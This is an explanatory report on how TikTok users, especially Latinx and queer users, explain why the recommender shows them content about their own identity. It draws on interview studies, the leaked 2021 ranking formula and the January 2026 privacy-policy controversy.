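# How TikTok users explain why they are shown content about their own identity

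## The For You feed and the idea of a folk theory

TikTok is a short-video app that more than a billion people open every month. Most of them spend their time on one screen, the For You feed (also called the For You Page, or FYP), which plays one video after another. Software called the recommender works out the order separately for each user. TikTok does not explain in detail why a given person gets a given video, so users come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. This report covers the folk theories of people who want the feed to contain videos about their own ethnic, cultural, racial, sexual or gender group, and who have noticed that it often does.

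For *We're not all construction workers*, Lutz and Aragon (2024) interviewed 19 Latinx TikTok users, people of Latin American descent living in the United States, about why they thought TikTok showed them Latinx videos. One was a 25-year-old woman who identifies as Tejana, a Texan of Mexican descent. TikTok kept suggesting people for her to follow, and she could tell at once from the walls behind them that they were in Texas. She thought TikTok might "just track my location", and she found this fun.

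The study lists her home as Philadelphia, so if TikTok was using her phone's location, she should have been seeing Pennsylvanian videos. Perhaps she had just moved from Texas or had used the app while visiting. But TikTok's recommender can also show Texan videos to someone in Philadelphia without using location data.

### How the recommender ranks videos

On Facebook, or on Twitter before 2016, people mostly saw what was posted or shared by accounts they had chosen to connect with. Following a creator on TikTok also brings some of that creator's videos into the feed, but most of the feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. A new user who follows nobody still gets a full feed.

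The recommender relies on users' behaviour, which *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) divides into explicit and implicit signals. Explicit signals are deliberate, such as a like, a follow or a tap on "Not Interested". Implicit signals are by-products of watching, above all how long a person stays with a video before swiping on. Nobody can use TikTok without sending implicit signals, and they are ambiguous. Someone who watches a video to the end out of annoyance produces the same watch time as someone who watches to the end because they love it.

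According to TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, the system gathers a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. For each video, it estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or skip it, and combines the estimates into a single score. It sorts the pool by score, then replaces some of the top videos if they are too similar. It also follows a few rules, such as including creators from the user's region and excluding videos from users under 16.

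The feed depends on these estimates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most large platforms make them in much the same way, by looking at how similar users responded to similar posts. Two people count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things. Age, gender, language and place help when a user first joins and the platform has no other information, but they soon matter much less than the record of what the person has watched. Narayanan estimates that someone who uses TikTok for an hour a day for four years, at 20 seconds a video with half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos.

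TikTok (2023) tells users that finishing a longer video is a strong indicator of interest and that sharing a country with the creator is a weak one, but it gives no weights. In December 2022 TikTok also announced a "Why this video" button, which offers reasons for a particular recommendation. These reasons are of limited help, since *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found a significant number of them illogical. Some videos also appear for no reason that a user could recognise, because TikTok deliberately mixes in material unrelated to a person's known interests. Anyone who tries to account for every video in the feed will therefore end up explaining some of these.

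Narayanan thinks people make too much of the secrecy around recommendation algorithms. He argues that the algorithms resemble one another, that engineers discuss them openly at conferences, and that what companies mainly keep secret is their effects. That seems right about recommenders in general, but it does little to explain to a woman in Philadelphia why she is seeing Texas in her feed.

### A scoring formula from 2021

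The nearest thing to a recipe came from a leak. In December 2021 the *New York Times* reported on an internal document that TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written for nontechnical colleagues, and TikTok confirmed that it was genuine. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the formula, which was already a simplified version, as follows:

Score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

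The *Times* did not define the terms. In the summary, each P is the predicted chance that a given user will like, comment on or play the video, E is the number of seconds the user is expected to watch, and each V is the value the company sets on that behaviour. Gizmodo Australia took the same symbols to be facts about the video, such as its number of likes and comments. The first reading is better because it fits TikTok's own description of combining predictions, and because scores built from plain counts would rank the videos in the same order for everybody.

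In an invented example, a like is worth 5 points, a comment 10, a play 1 and each second of watching 0.1. One video shows a quinceañera (a girl's fifteenth-birthday party) in San Antonio, and another shows a dog on a skateboard. The user has spent the past month watching videos of Tejano music and family cookouts to the end.

| | Value | Quinceañera: prediction | Points | Dog: prediction | Points |
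|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Seconds watched | 0.1 | 24 | 2.4 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Play | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 4.0 | | 2.1 |

The quinceañera video is shown first, and watch time accounts for 1.5 of the 1.9 points separating it from the dog video. Its expected watch time is 24 seconds because people with a viewing history like hers watched for about that long. Many of those people will be Mexican American, since they are the most likely to linger on Tejano music, but ethnicity is not part of the calculation. If a user without that history had an expected watch time of 4 seconds and everything else stayed the same, the quinceañera video's score would drop to 2.0 and the dog video would be shown first.

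So a feed can come to match someone's ethnicity even though the formula has no field for it. Narayanan gives an example from Netflix, where users complained that the company was choosing thumbnails by race: Black users saw a film advertised with a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix answered that it does not ask for anyone's race. Both sides could be right, because race shapes viewing habits to some degree, and a system that sorts people by those habits can end up sorting them approximately by race. Similarly, a woman in Philadelphia who lingers on videos of Texan streets will get more of them, and to her the result looks just like location tracking.

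Her theory is still not foolish, because TikTok does use region. Patrick K. Lin, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, notes that the app has long collected location information from SIM cards and IP addresses. Its August 2024 policy ruled out collecting precise GPS data from US users, but the January 2026 policy allows it in some circumstances. The sum also doesn't rule out that TikTok holds information about ethnicity. TikTok's published list of signals doesn't include ethnicity, but the company calls that list non-exhaustive. IBTimes UK's *What US TikTok Knows About You* quotes the current US privacy policy as covering racial or ethnic origin that users disclose in surveys or in their own posts.

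The formula is also five years old. TikTok says that it keeps reassessing its factors and weights, and its current list of predictions is longer and includes following the creator, finishing the video and tapping the soundtrack. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the US app and, according to Fortune (2026), is to "retrain" the recommender using only US data. Four months later the Office of Senator Markey complained in a letter that the venture had released little about how or when. Nobody outside the company can say how closely the 2021 formula matches the current system, but it is still a fair illustration of the type.

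### What a folk theory is

The Tejana woman's guess about her location is a folk theory in the academic sense. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) repeats the usual definition, which comes from a 2017 paper about Twitter by DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz. Folk theories are "intuitive, informal theories" that people develop to explain what a technological system does, and that guide how they react to it. A folk theory can be incomplete, and it can even contradict itself for years without causing the person who holds it much trouble.

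The early work was on Facebook. In 2015 and 2016, Eslami and colleagues, and separately Rader and colleagues, studied what people believed about how a feed delivers posts. They found that awareness of any algorithm was low, and that different groups of users held distinct theories, which affected how they used the site. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz then studied a large, hostile reaction among Twitter users to a change in that platform. They doubted that awareness was as low as it had seemed, because earlier studies had paid too little attention to vague, abstract ideas about algorithms. Even the belief that "the site decides what I see" is a theory, although it includes no mechanism.

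Later research paid more attention to how people form and revise such theories, a process called folk theorization. To show why it is needed, DeVito imagines a closeted queer woman on Facebook who believes that the site sends posts to people with matching interests. She adds many tags to her queer posts that her family would never care about, and for a month this works perfectly. Then Facebook changes something she can't see, and she has to start again.

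Users' beliefs about the feed are worth studying, even though they may well be false, because a false belief can still change what TikTok shows. Someone who thinks that likes teach the recommender will like videos on purpose, and the recommender will process those likes as it does any others. Masood and colleagues describe a loop in which the user's theory shapes their behaviour, the behaviour goes back into the system, and the user takes the next change in the feed as a personal response. Beliefs can also affect what people do without affecting the software. The Twitter users in the 2017 paper were protesting against the change as they understood it, and how well they understood it made little difference to the protest. For designers, a widespread mistake is useful evidence that the product is hard to understand.

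Folk theories are not necessarily reliable evidence of how the recommender works. Masood and colleagues complain that most of what is known about these systems comes from users' accounts of their own experience, and their data contradict one popular theory, that each action a user takes immediately changes what the feed shows next.

### Why people look for their own group in the feed

Identity-relevant content means videos that a user takes to be about, by or for a group they belong to. For example, a clip of a Texan street is identity-relevant to a Tejana who recognises it, but not to most other people.

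The people Lutz and Aragon interviewed wanted such videos for reasons that had little to do with passing the time. A Brazilian man described a samba challenge that gave him a sense of belonging. A Cuban immigrant made a point of following Hispanic accounts to keep up his Spanish. A woman of Indigenous descent watched videos reflecting her family's region as part of reclaiming an identity. Several said they had seen Latinx content less regularly on other social media, as one would expect if those platforms depend more on whom a user already knows. TikTok's feed shows many videos by strangers, which suits people who know few others like themselves.

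Users may also have a more general reason to try to explain the feed. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) argue that TikTok users see their own self-concept reflected in the feed and recognise parts of themselves in the strangers who appear there. If so, a video about their own group shows them people like themselves and implies that TikTok has worked out that they belong to that group, so they would naturally wonder how it did.

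### What interviews can and cannot show

Nearly everything known about these beliefs comes from small interview studies in the United States. Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, and Lee and colleagues interviewed 24.

Interviews are the right way to find out which explanations people hold and what the feed means to them. A log of the Cuban immigrant's follows would list the accounts but not the reason for following them. But interviewees can report only what seemed to happen, not what the recommender did, and interviewers often can't check even that. Lutz and Aragon, for example, chose the discussion videos themselves, partly so that participants didn't have to show a researcher their private feeds. They also asked people directly for their hypotheses, so some of the answers may have been made up on the spot. The Tejana woman's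 "maybe" sounds a little like that. DeVito's 2021 study is less prone to this problem because it followed 25 queer participants through seven weeks of prompts and so could capture theories in use.

Small samples cannot show how common a theory is, and recruitment can bias which theories researchers find. Lutz and Aragon accepted only people who already saw Latinx content in their feeds. That makes sense for a study of how people explain such content, but it excluded Latinx users whom TikTok had never shown any, and they might have had much less positive theories about why.

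## Where users' theories about the feed come from

Users start to form folk theories when something in their feed seems to need explaining. In early research on Facebook, this was often a disappointment, such as not seeing a close friend's post. On TikTok, it can also be a feed that fits better than the user expected. Valeria, a 23-year-old in Costa Rica who identifies as queer, said Instagram had never shown her queer content, but TikTok was showing her lots of it by the second time she used it. Videos for lesbians then gave way to videos for people who call themselves queer. Siles and Meléndez-Moran (2021) report her story in *The most aggressive of algorithms* as an example of how quickly and precisely users believe TikTok adapts to them.

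After noticing something, users gather information, settle on a cause, and revise the explanation if the feed or the platform changes. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) bases its account of these steps on information foraging theory, which describes how people search when useful information is scarce and they aren't sure what they need. They pick up whatever looks helpful and piece it together into something they can act on. A folk theory made this way has to be useful but not necessarily correct. One student, who had recently come to the United States from India, noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags and concluded that hashtags decided who saw a post. The student started adding them and got more attention from the intended audience. Nobody checked whether the hashtags were responsible, since the student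 had no reason to doubt it.

### What people see and what they hear

DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 around a large university in the American Midwest. Each talked about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, whichever they posted to most. The questions were mainly about who would see the participant's own posts, so the findings apply only loosely to people who watch TikTok. During each interview, the interviewers listed every factor the participant thought the platform used. They put these factors on cards and asked the participant to arrange them into a model of the system. Then they added cards with factors the participant hadn't mentioned and asked for a second model.

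Most participants (89%) drew on what the researchers call endogenous information, which comes from the platform itself. Half combined it with exogenous information, which comes from elsewhere, such as friends or the news. The distinction depends on the source, so a magazine article about Facebook's news feed is exogenous even if somebody reads it on Facebook.

People got endogenous information from small details. One participant's brother, who liked cat pictures, kept getting wrestling videos too, and the participant attributed this to an old like on a post with the wrestler John Cena. Another saw a button for hiding similar content and concluded that content must be a factor, since the button would otherwise have no purpose. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the idea that Instagram used location, because posts by friends in the United States didn't rank above posts by friends at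 home. The Tejana woman in Philadelphia used similar reasoning to conclude that TikTok did use location. Both had little evidence. The student may have interacted more with the friends in Singapore, which would have hidden any effect of location.

Outside information often came from someone close to the participant. One participant began tagging friends on Facebook without realising how many people would see the tags. A friend called to complain and explained the privacy settings, which the participant's mother had already recommended. Participants who relied only on outside information all scored below average on a test of web skills, while those who relied only on information from the platform all scored above average. Judging by the percentages, only three of the 28 participants were in the first group, so this is weak evidence at most.

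TikTok users form theories about the feed by using the app, comparing it with other platforms and listening to friends. Siles and Meléndez-Moran held seven focus groups in the summer of 2020 with 35 Costa Rican users, all students or recent graduates. The researchers did not use the word "algorithm" in their questions, but participants in every group brought it up within ten minutes. Nicolás learned about the system by pressing on a video and finding that he could mark it as uninteresting. Laura worked out what set TikTok apart by comparing it with Instagram, where she mostly saw people she followed. Daniela's friends told her that her feed would be a jumble at first and that she would have to help TikTok learn her tastes.

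Camila learned about the algorithm from TikTok creators, who explained it while asking viewers to do things that would help their videos go viral. By DeVito and colleagues' definition this is exogenous information, but it reaches users through the feed, so the recommender also selects which explanations of itself they see. Creators also have an interest in these explanations, because telling viewers that commenting will bring them similar videos gets the creators more comments.

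### Settling on a cause, and changing it

Most of the 28 participants used more than one factor to explain the feed. One noticed that celebrities appeared high in Instagram's feed, guessed that the company favored them because they bring in money, and then added posting frequency and location as factors. Others checked a hunch before relying on it. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected Facebook's feed, because strangers' posts turned up when a friend had commented on them. This participant watched what happened after liking things, talked to friends, and finally felt sure when a boyfriend said the same. The boyfriend had read it on Reddit, so his confirmation was only as reliable as that post.

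The researchers judged 61% of the theories malleable and 29% rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors in their model after seeing the extra cards. Another refused all the new cards and said they trusted their own observations. This measure is rough, since some people may accept a researcher's card just to be polite. But the people with rigid theories had mostly relied on the platform alone, and the same could happen on TikTok. Someone who believes that TikTok knows they are Mexican, and who lingers on Mexican videos, will get more of them and take this as proof. Talking to a Mexican friend whose feed looks quite different might raise some doubt.

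### From bare awareness to mechanism

DeVito's seven-week study of queer users looked at how elaborate people's theories are and what people do when a platform changes. She recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements and excluded influencers. In the summer of 2019, she gave participants a weekly task. They drew the path their posts take to the people who see them, listed every change they had noticed on social platforms in four years, and wrote a letter to a social media company's chief executive. Each then did a text-message interview of about 75 minutes.

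DeVito used these answers, especially the drawings, to distinguish four levels of complexity. Her participants talked mostly about platforms such as Facebook, Tumblr and Twitter, but remarks by the Costa Rican TikTok users illustrate the lower three levels. The example for the highest level is invented.

| Level | What the person believes | A TikTok example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Some automatic system is at work, with no particular effect | Valentina knows that algorithms exist, probably because of her communication degree |
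| Causal powers | The system has a specific effect | Catalina expects the algorithm to get rid of videos that don't belong in her feed |
| Mechanistic fragments | The system weighs several factors | Daniela lists likes, watch time and visits to a creator's profile |
| Mechanistic ordering | The factors work in a certain order or by a certain path | TikTok first picks out videos in languages I watch, then ranks them mainly by watch time and a little by likes |

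A single remark isn't enough to establish a person's level of understanding. Valentina also worried that one misplaced like could disturb her feed, so she knew more than that algorithms exist. Some theories also fall between levels. A user who says "They just track my location" mentions one factor, which is more than the causal powers level requires but less than the mechanistic fragments level does.

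The levels measure how complex a theory is, and a complex theory can still be wrong. One of DeVito's participants drew a flowchart of Facebook-style decisions, in which posts with many likes went to the top and others went to a niche audience. The flowchart included an image-analysis step that the participant had assumed. DeVito thinks people can move up a level, because knowing what a system does tells them where to look for how it does it. However, her study mostly shows where each person stood and does not follow anyone from one level to the next.

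The levels matter most when something changes. Every participant had noticed changes, including a few who first said there had been none. New buttons and layouts were the easiest to spot. When people described a change that was algorithmic, they connected it with an algorithm only about a third of the time. Even those who did could be unsure of the cause. One participant who got fewer reactions on Facebook than five years earlier wondered whether the algorithm had changed or friends were logging on less. A TikTok user who starts to see fewer Latinx videos has the same difficulty identifying the cause, and also has to consider whether their own habits have changed.

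People at the two lower levels tended to wait and watch, or to try things out for about an hour. People at the two upper levels asked friends, read news and help pages, and sometimes ran experiments. Participants saw adapting as work, and most were willing to do it only if the platform still served what they took to be its purpose, which DeVito calls its perceived spirit. One left Tumblr when it banned adult content, because it had been a place for exploring sexuality and there was no longer anything to adapt to. So a theory may go unrevised because the user has left the platform.

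DeVito warns that her study does not thoroughly account for race. She and two of her three assistants are white, and she thinks they may have missed ways in which race affects attitudes to platforms. Her levels should still be usable for theories about ethnic content, but her account of when people bother to adapt may need changing.

### Stories about the algorithm

People learn about TikTok's algorithm partly from other users' accounts of their experiences. Thirty young adults in the United Kingdom, most of them Londoners between 18 and 24, discussed such accounts in interviews in 2020 and 2021. They used TikTok mainly to switch off, scrolling without much purpose, and nearly all of them had seen "if you see this" videos. In a typical one, a creator says the algorithm shows people others like themselves, so anyone watching must be single, a university student and living in London.

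Velta, a recent graduate living alone during lockdown, saw a video like this in which every item applied to her. It had no hashtags, and she wondered how TikTok knew. A psychology student who saw one thought of the common joke that phones listen to conversations, but he didn't mind, because he expected an app with a For You feed to track some things. A politics student was scared for a moment and wondered, laughing, whether China was monitoring everyone.

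None of them learned how the recommender works. The video gave a description that fit them but didn't explain why they were shown it, so each viewer fell back on what they already thought about surveillance and apparently kept much the same opinion. The critic Walter Benjamin distinguished information, which has value only if someone can verify it, from stories, which pass on experience. "If you see this" videos look like information because viewers can check whether the description fits, but they work as stories. They remind people of the algorithm when they would otherwise scroll without thinking about it.

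The match is also weaker evidence than it feels. Watch time alone could direct the video to single students in London, just as it can fit a feed to someone's ethnicity. Viewers who don't match will probably swipe past the video and forget it.

"TikTok rest area" videos interrupt the scrolling in a different way. They are usually one calm, unedited shot with soft music or the sound of rain, and a caption telling viewers they have reached a rest area and can stay as long as they like. Some remind people to drink water or put the phone down. These videos are also stories about the algorithm, in this case about how hard it is to stop watching. Their effect is uncertain because none of the 30 participants had seen one. The closest evidence comes from Will, who had moved to YouTube's short videos and said that a comment like "it's 3 am, why am I here?" would make him stop.

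Such videos do sometimes teach people something. Iris, another of the 30, became fully aware that there was an algorithm only when she saw people on TikTok joking about it, much as Camila in Costa Rica learned of it from creators. In DeVito's terms, a joke can bring someone to basic awareness but does little to help them get further.

### How understanding changes with use

People need such reminders partly because their attention to the algorithm comes and goes. *Learning to like TikTok . . . and not* (Siles González, Valerio Alfaro and Meléndez Moran, 2022) studied 43 Costa Ricans who were using the app for the first time. They kept diaries for a month and took part in focus groups. The study treats awareness of the algorithm as a process made up of five activities: managing expectations of what TikTok is, "training" it, feeling that the feed has become personal, coping when recommendations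 get better and worse, and rejecting the app in various ways. Awareness in this sense doesn't simply accumulate, since a user who felt the feed was personal may then have to make sense of a run of poor recommendations.

The 2020 focus groups suggest that users' explanations change as they spend more time on the app. At first, users took irrelevant videos as a sign that TikTok didn't know them yet. Later, when the feed suited them, they stopped intervening and left the choice of videos to the algorithm. Mario said that an unwanted video at that stage came as a shock, as though the algorithm were being disrespectful. So users can explain the same video differently depending on how long they have used the app. Lutz and Aragon interviewed people once, so they recorded the theories people held at that moment. Studies that follow users over time would help show how these theories change, but Felaco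 (2025), writing in the *International Journal of Communication*, still calls research on awareness of TikTok's algorithm limited.

### The people behind the algorithm

Users can think hard about an algorithm without thinking about who made it. *Strategic Knowledge* (2021), from the research institute Data & Society, describes teenagers working together in the comments to figure out how TikTok works, and calls the result "algorithmic folklore". In one video, a creator asked why TikTok, if it could tell who its users were, showed trans people's videos to conservatives who might attack them. Commenters answered that TikTok did this on purpose because arguments keep people on the app.

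Data & Society argues that these discussions lack questions that explicitly criticise the people behind the algorithm. The teenagers debate the incentives in the code, but not the staff who write it or the managers who approve it. The essay suggests that young users may not realise how much human decisions shape the results, or may lack the time and energy to investigate.

The essay's evidence is a handful of videos and comment threads, and its example partly contradicts its claim, because the commenters did accuse TikTok of acting for profit. The participant in the 2018 study who thought Instagram favoured celebrities for money made a similar accusation. It seems fairer to say that users often guess at a company's motive but seldom ask who made a decision or whether it could have been different. This fits the Costa Rican focus groups, where only a few participants connected the algorithm's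 "aggressiveness" with surveillance by the company. When Lutz and Aragon asked about data such as location, none of their interviewees expressed unease that TikTok might be collecting it.

How people picture the algorithm affects how they respond to it. Someone who thinks of it as a force of nature will try to adjust their behaviour to it, by liking or skipping videos more carefully. Someone who thinks of it as a set of choices made by employees might also ask the company to choose differently.

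### Friends, partners and family

Everything so far could also apply to someone who wants more cooking videos. When the videos are about users' own identity, though, the people who help them explain the feed are often the same people who help them recognise what it shows, or who send them the videos.

Users' friends also affect whether they notice that a video reflects their identity. In Lutz and Aragon's study, a Cuban immigrant who was keeping up his Spanish called certain videos authentic because he knew the music and because his Cuban friends would have taken pictures like those on trips back to the island. Without such friends, he might have seen only pleasant holiday videos and had no reason to wonder why TikTok showed them to him.

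The people who can help a user explain the feed differ between groups. Someone with a Mexican background usually has Mexican relatives and can compare feeds with a cousin. Queer people often grow up in families where nobody else is queer. Valeria's mother, for example, couldn't have told her why the videos had changed. Queer users may therefore depend more on friends, online groups and strangers in the feed, and so on theories that reach them through the system they are trying to understand.

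Shared sources also complicate the research. Lutz and Aragon recruited partly through the first author's own networks and the mailing lists of cultural groups, a sensible way to reach Latinx users. But if several interviewees give the same explanation, they may have observed the same thing independently or heard it from the same people.

Some interviewees also thought that friends influenced their feeds, and that Cubans and Mexicans who sent each other TikToks were introducing new kinds of content into each other's feeds. A 22-year-old woman of Mexican descent in Boston got many Mexican videos, but also Peruvian ones, which she attributed to her Peruvian partner, and Guatemalan ones, which she attributed to a close friend. Her feed would look the same whether TikTok registered whom she was in touch with or she simply watched Peruvian videos for longer because of her partner.

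## The voluntary and involuntary factors users name

Lutz and Aragon's interviewees gave ten explanations for the Latinx videos in their feeds, one of which was their friends. Everyone also credited their own likes and follows. Nine people thought TikTok was eavesdropping on them, and four thought their Hispanic names contributed. Lutz and Aragon divided the explanations into voluntary factors, which are steps users deliberately take to influence the feed, and involuntary factors, such as location, which users believe TikTok takes into account without their intending it. The counts depend a good deal on whom the researchers asked and how.

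### Who took part

Everyone entered the study through an online survey in English or Spanish. Lutz and Aragon recruited through the first author's networks, the mailing lists of cultural groups, flyers on and around one campus, and direct messages to TikTok users whose public profiles identified them as Latinx. Respondents had to be adults living in the United States who understood English or Spanish, identified as Latinx, used TikTok, and already saw Latinx content in their feeds. Of the 119 people who started the survey, 65 finished it, and 59 of those were eligible and gave usable answers. Together, these 59 people had ties to 14 Latin American countries, but 39 had ties to Mexico.

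Nineteen people then did Zoom interviews, which lasted about 45 minutes, and each received a $30 gift card. Seventeen spoke English and two spoke Spanish. Eleven were Mexican or of Mexican descent, and the rest had roots in Cuba, El Salvador, Bolivia, Peru, Ecuador or Brazil. They were 19 to 34 years old, with an average age of 25. Seven were US-born with US-born parents, six were US-born children of immigrants, four were immigrants, and two had experience of being undocumented.

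The interviewer first asked how each person's Latinx identity had formed and changed over the years, then what they did and saw on TikTok and why they thought it showed them Latinx content. Each interviewee also chose one of their identities, such as Mexican, and ranked photographs of faces and nine TikTok videos by how well they represented it. The researchers used this exercise to get people talking, and analysed the conversation, not the rankings. Starting with identity may have affected the answers about TikTok. Someone who has just described their family's history might think of their surname as a reason more readily than how long they spend on each video.

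The interviewees were probably keener on TikTok than most. Lutz and Aragon acknowledge that people with good experiences of the app were more likely to take part, and 86% of their survey respondents said the feed made them happy. All 19 interviewees also said they followed Latinx creators who turned up in their feeds, compared with 83% of survey respondents. Since the 83% includes the interviewees, the rate among the other 40 respondents was probably about 75%.

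The requirement that participants already see Latinx content affects the list of factors more directly. The screening probably excluded people who had followed Latinx creators and liked their videos but still saw little Latinx content, and those people had the most reason to doubt that following and liking make a difference.

The sample was also young, and Lutz and Aragon suspect its political views were skewed, since so many interviewees talked readily about white privilege. Messaging people who identified themselves as Latinx in their profiles probably also raised the number of interviewees who post about being Latinx.

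### The ten factors

The counts below come from Lutz and Aragon. They recorded most factors only as short labels, so the last column gives the most likely reasoning behind each one.

| Factor | Type | Interviewees (of 19) | How it would bring in Latinx videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following Latinx creators | Voluntary | 19 | Their new videos appear, along with videos by similar creators |
| Liking Latinx videos | Voluntary | 19 | TikTok looks for more videos like the ones the user liked |
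| Using the search bar to find Latinx content | Voluntary | 9 | The user tells TikTok in words what they want |
| Looking up content by hashtag | Voluntary | 8 | The user picks a label that creators have put on their videos |
| Posting about their own Latinx experiences | Voluntary | 7 | TikTok learns the user's background or interests from their posts |
| Reposting, stitching and using other creator tools | Voluntary | 4 | The user connects their account with other people's Latinx videos |
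| Friends sending them Latinx videos in the app | Involuntary | 11 | TikTok takes the video, or the friendship, as a sign of interest |
| TikTok eavesdropping on them | Involuntary | 9 | The phone's microphone picks up what the user talks about |
| Location of the user and their device | Involuntary | 7 | TikTok favours videos from the user's area, or popular there |
| Having a Hispanic name | Involuntary | 4 | TikTok guesses the user's ethnicity from their name |

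With only 19 people, the difference between nine and eight is too small to be meaningful. The low counts are also hard to interpret because Lutz and Aragon describe open-ended questions, not a checklist. The four people who mentioned their names as a factor probably just happened to think of it, and the other 15 may not have considered it. The extra cards in the 2018 study of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram users were one way to reduce this problem.

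Someone who follows a Salvadoran cook will get some of her videos, and users' theory is that TikTok will then show them other Salvadoran or Latinx creators. Interviewees also saw this kind of effort as a responsibility and a way to stay connected to their community, which may help explain why they all did it, whatever they thought about the software.

Searching and looking up hashtags help users when likes and follows don't work well, because users can't like videos they are never shown. The three Afrolatinx interviewees said they had to seek out Afrolatinx videos because TikTok recommended them less often. Other participants used hashtags to learn about Indigenous identities.

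Fewer people mentioned the factors that involve making something. Only four of the 19 named reposting, which shares someone else's video with one's own followers, or stitching, which puts a clip of it at the start of one's own video. This isn't surprising, since most people on TikTok mainly watch.

A video sent by a friend could affect a user's feed because the two accounts are connected or because the user watches it. As with the woman whose partner is Peruvian, the feed would look much the same either way.

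Lutz and Aragon give no example of eavesdropping, but people usually describe talking about something and then seeing a video about it. If a Latinx family speaks Spanish, the language could also reveal something about their identity.

The location theory would work better in some places than in others. One interviewee lived in McAllen, Texas, on the Mexican border, where a feed that favoured local videos would show plenty of Mexican American life. Another, a 19-year-old from an Ecuadorian family, lived in a small city in Minnesota, where the same feed would probably show her very little about her own background. A name doesn't depend on where the user lives, but García could belong to a Mexican or a Cuban, and many Filipinos have Spanish surnames too.

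### Problems with the division

Lutz and Aragon define voluntary factors by what the user is trying to do, and involuntary factors by what the user believes TikTok takes into account. A factor can meet both definitions, and several don't clearly meet either.

Friends' messages are the clearest problem for the division between voluntary and involuntary factors. A friend deliberately sends the video, but it is the recipient's feed that changes. The recipient has some control too, since they can ask for more, send some back or leave the message unopened. If two cousins sent each other Mexican videos to fill each other's feeds, it would be odd to call that involuntary. Yet friends' messages are the most common involuntary factor in the study, which 11 of the 19 named. The next most common is eavesdropping, which nine named.

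Likes raise a different difficulty. Everyone said they intentionally liked Latinx videos, but people like videos for different reasons. One person might like a video because its song reminds her of her grandmother, while another likes it because she wants more songs like that and thinks TikTok will recommend them. The recommender receives the same signal from both, but only the second person is acting on a folk theory. A single person probably does both. Lutz and Aragon report that all 19 took deliberate steps to get Latinx content into their feeds, so there is no reason to doubt that they cared about the outcome. It is less clear that each of them had a theory about likes in particular.

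The same goes for posting. Someone who makes a video about growing up with Bolivian parents is usually addressing other people, and any effect on her own feed may be a by-product.

Names and locations are facts about a person, but users have some control over how much of this TikTok learns. They can put a nickname on their profile or refuse the app permission to use their phone's location, but they cannot easily hide the country of their SIM card.

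It would be clearer to ask, for each factor, who acted and whether they were trying to influence the feed. Users who follow an account as a hint to TikTok are trying to influence it, while users who like a video because they enjoyed it are not. A friend who sends the user a message is usually not thinking about the recommender, and a surname involves no action by anyone. To learn whether people were trying to influence the feed, interviewers would need to ask why they like, follow and post, and count the reasons separately.

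### The missing factor

Watch time does not appear in the table, even though Lutz and Aragon list choosing to watch particular videos among the behaviours that TikTok learns from. Daniela, in the Costa Rican focus groups, named watch time as a factor.

Perhaps the interviewees didn't think of watch time. People remember tapping a heart or typing a search, but few remember how long they spent on each video. The voluntary and involuntary categories may also have left no place for it. Watching is something users do, unlike having a particular surname, but most people don't do it to influence the feed. Some interviewees did think of behaviour more broadly. Four thought they had given TikTok conflicting information about their ethnicity, largely by interacting with videos that several groups enjoy, such as sports or anything in Spanish, or with people from other groups.

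The omission limits what we can learn from the other answers. A woman who has a Hispanic name, lives in Texas and gets videos from her Mexican friends is also likely to spend longer on Mexican videos. If she doesn't think of watch time, she will credit one of the things she does think of. Users could give any of the involuntary factors too much credit in this way, though each may still have some effect.

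### Interviewees who did not mind

Nine of the 19 interviewees thought TikTok was eavesdropping on them, so the group's lack of unease about data collection is striking. Like the Tejana woman, people often enjoyed getting very local videos.

Interviewees may have felt unease about data collection that they did not voice. The interviewer asked about it while discussing why people saw videos they liked, which drew attention to the benefit rather than any harm. Some may have accepted surveillance as part of using a phone, as the psychology student in London did when he said he expected some tracking. People who were seriously worried about TikTok might not have been using it, or might not have volunteered for a recorded call.

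### The alarm of January 2026

Two years later, many US users reacted very differently to TikTok collecting information about who they were. On 22 January 2026, they opened the app to a pop-up that required them to accept new terms before they could keep scrolling. A joint venture had just taken over the US app, and its investors include Oracle, the software company chaired by Larry Ellison, a supporter of President Trump. Users found "citizenship or immigration status" in the new privacy policy's list of sensitive information that TikTok may process. They shared screenshots and warned that the company had begun collecting far more data.

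The phrase frightened users because of what the government was doing at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *TikTok users panic over the app's 'immigration data' collection*, reported calls for a boycott and linked the panic to the expansion of immigration enforcement in Minnesota, where federal agents had just shot dead a protester, Alex Pretti. A month earlier, US Customs and Border Protection had proposed requiring certain visitors to hand over five years of their social media history.

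EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app's US takeover* reports this increase for the five days after the deal, using Sensor Tower data, but notes that TikTok did not lose a large share of its US users. Many of those leaving cited the privacy policy. Others objected to the new owners, and the app had severe technical problems that week, which some took for censorship. The increase therefore reflects general distrust of the company, and only part of it concerns immigration status.

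Fiesler (2026), in *Fears about TikTok's policy changes point to a deeper problem*, compared the policy with earlier versions and found the same list in the August 2024 version. Fiesler, who studies technology policy at the University of Colorado Boulder and also makes TikTok videos, points out that both versions concern "information you disclose". Under this wording, an undocumented student discloses her status by posting about it, and TikTok has to process that information to show the video. The clause does not mean that TikTok asks users for their immigration papers.

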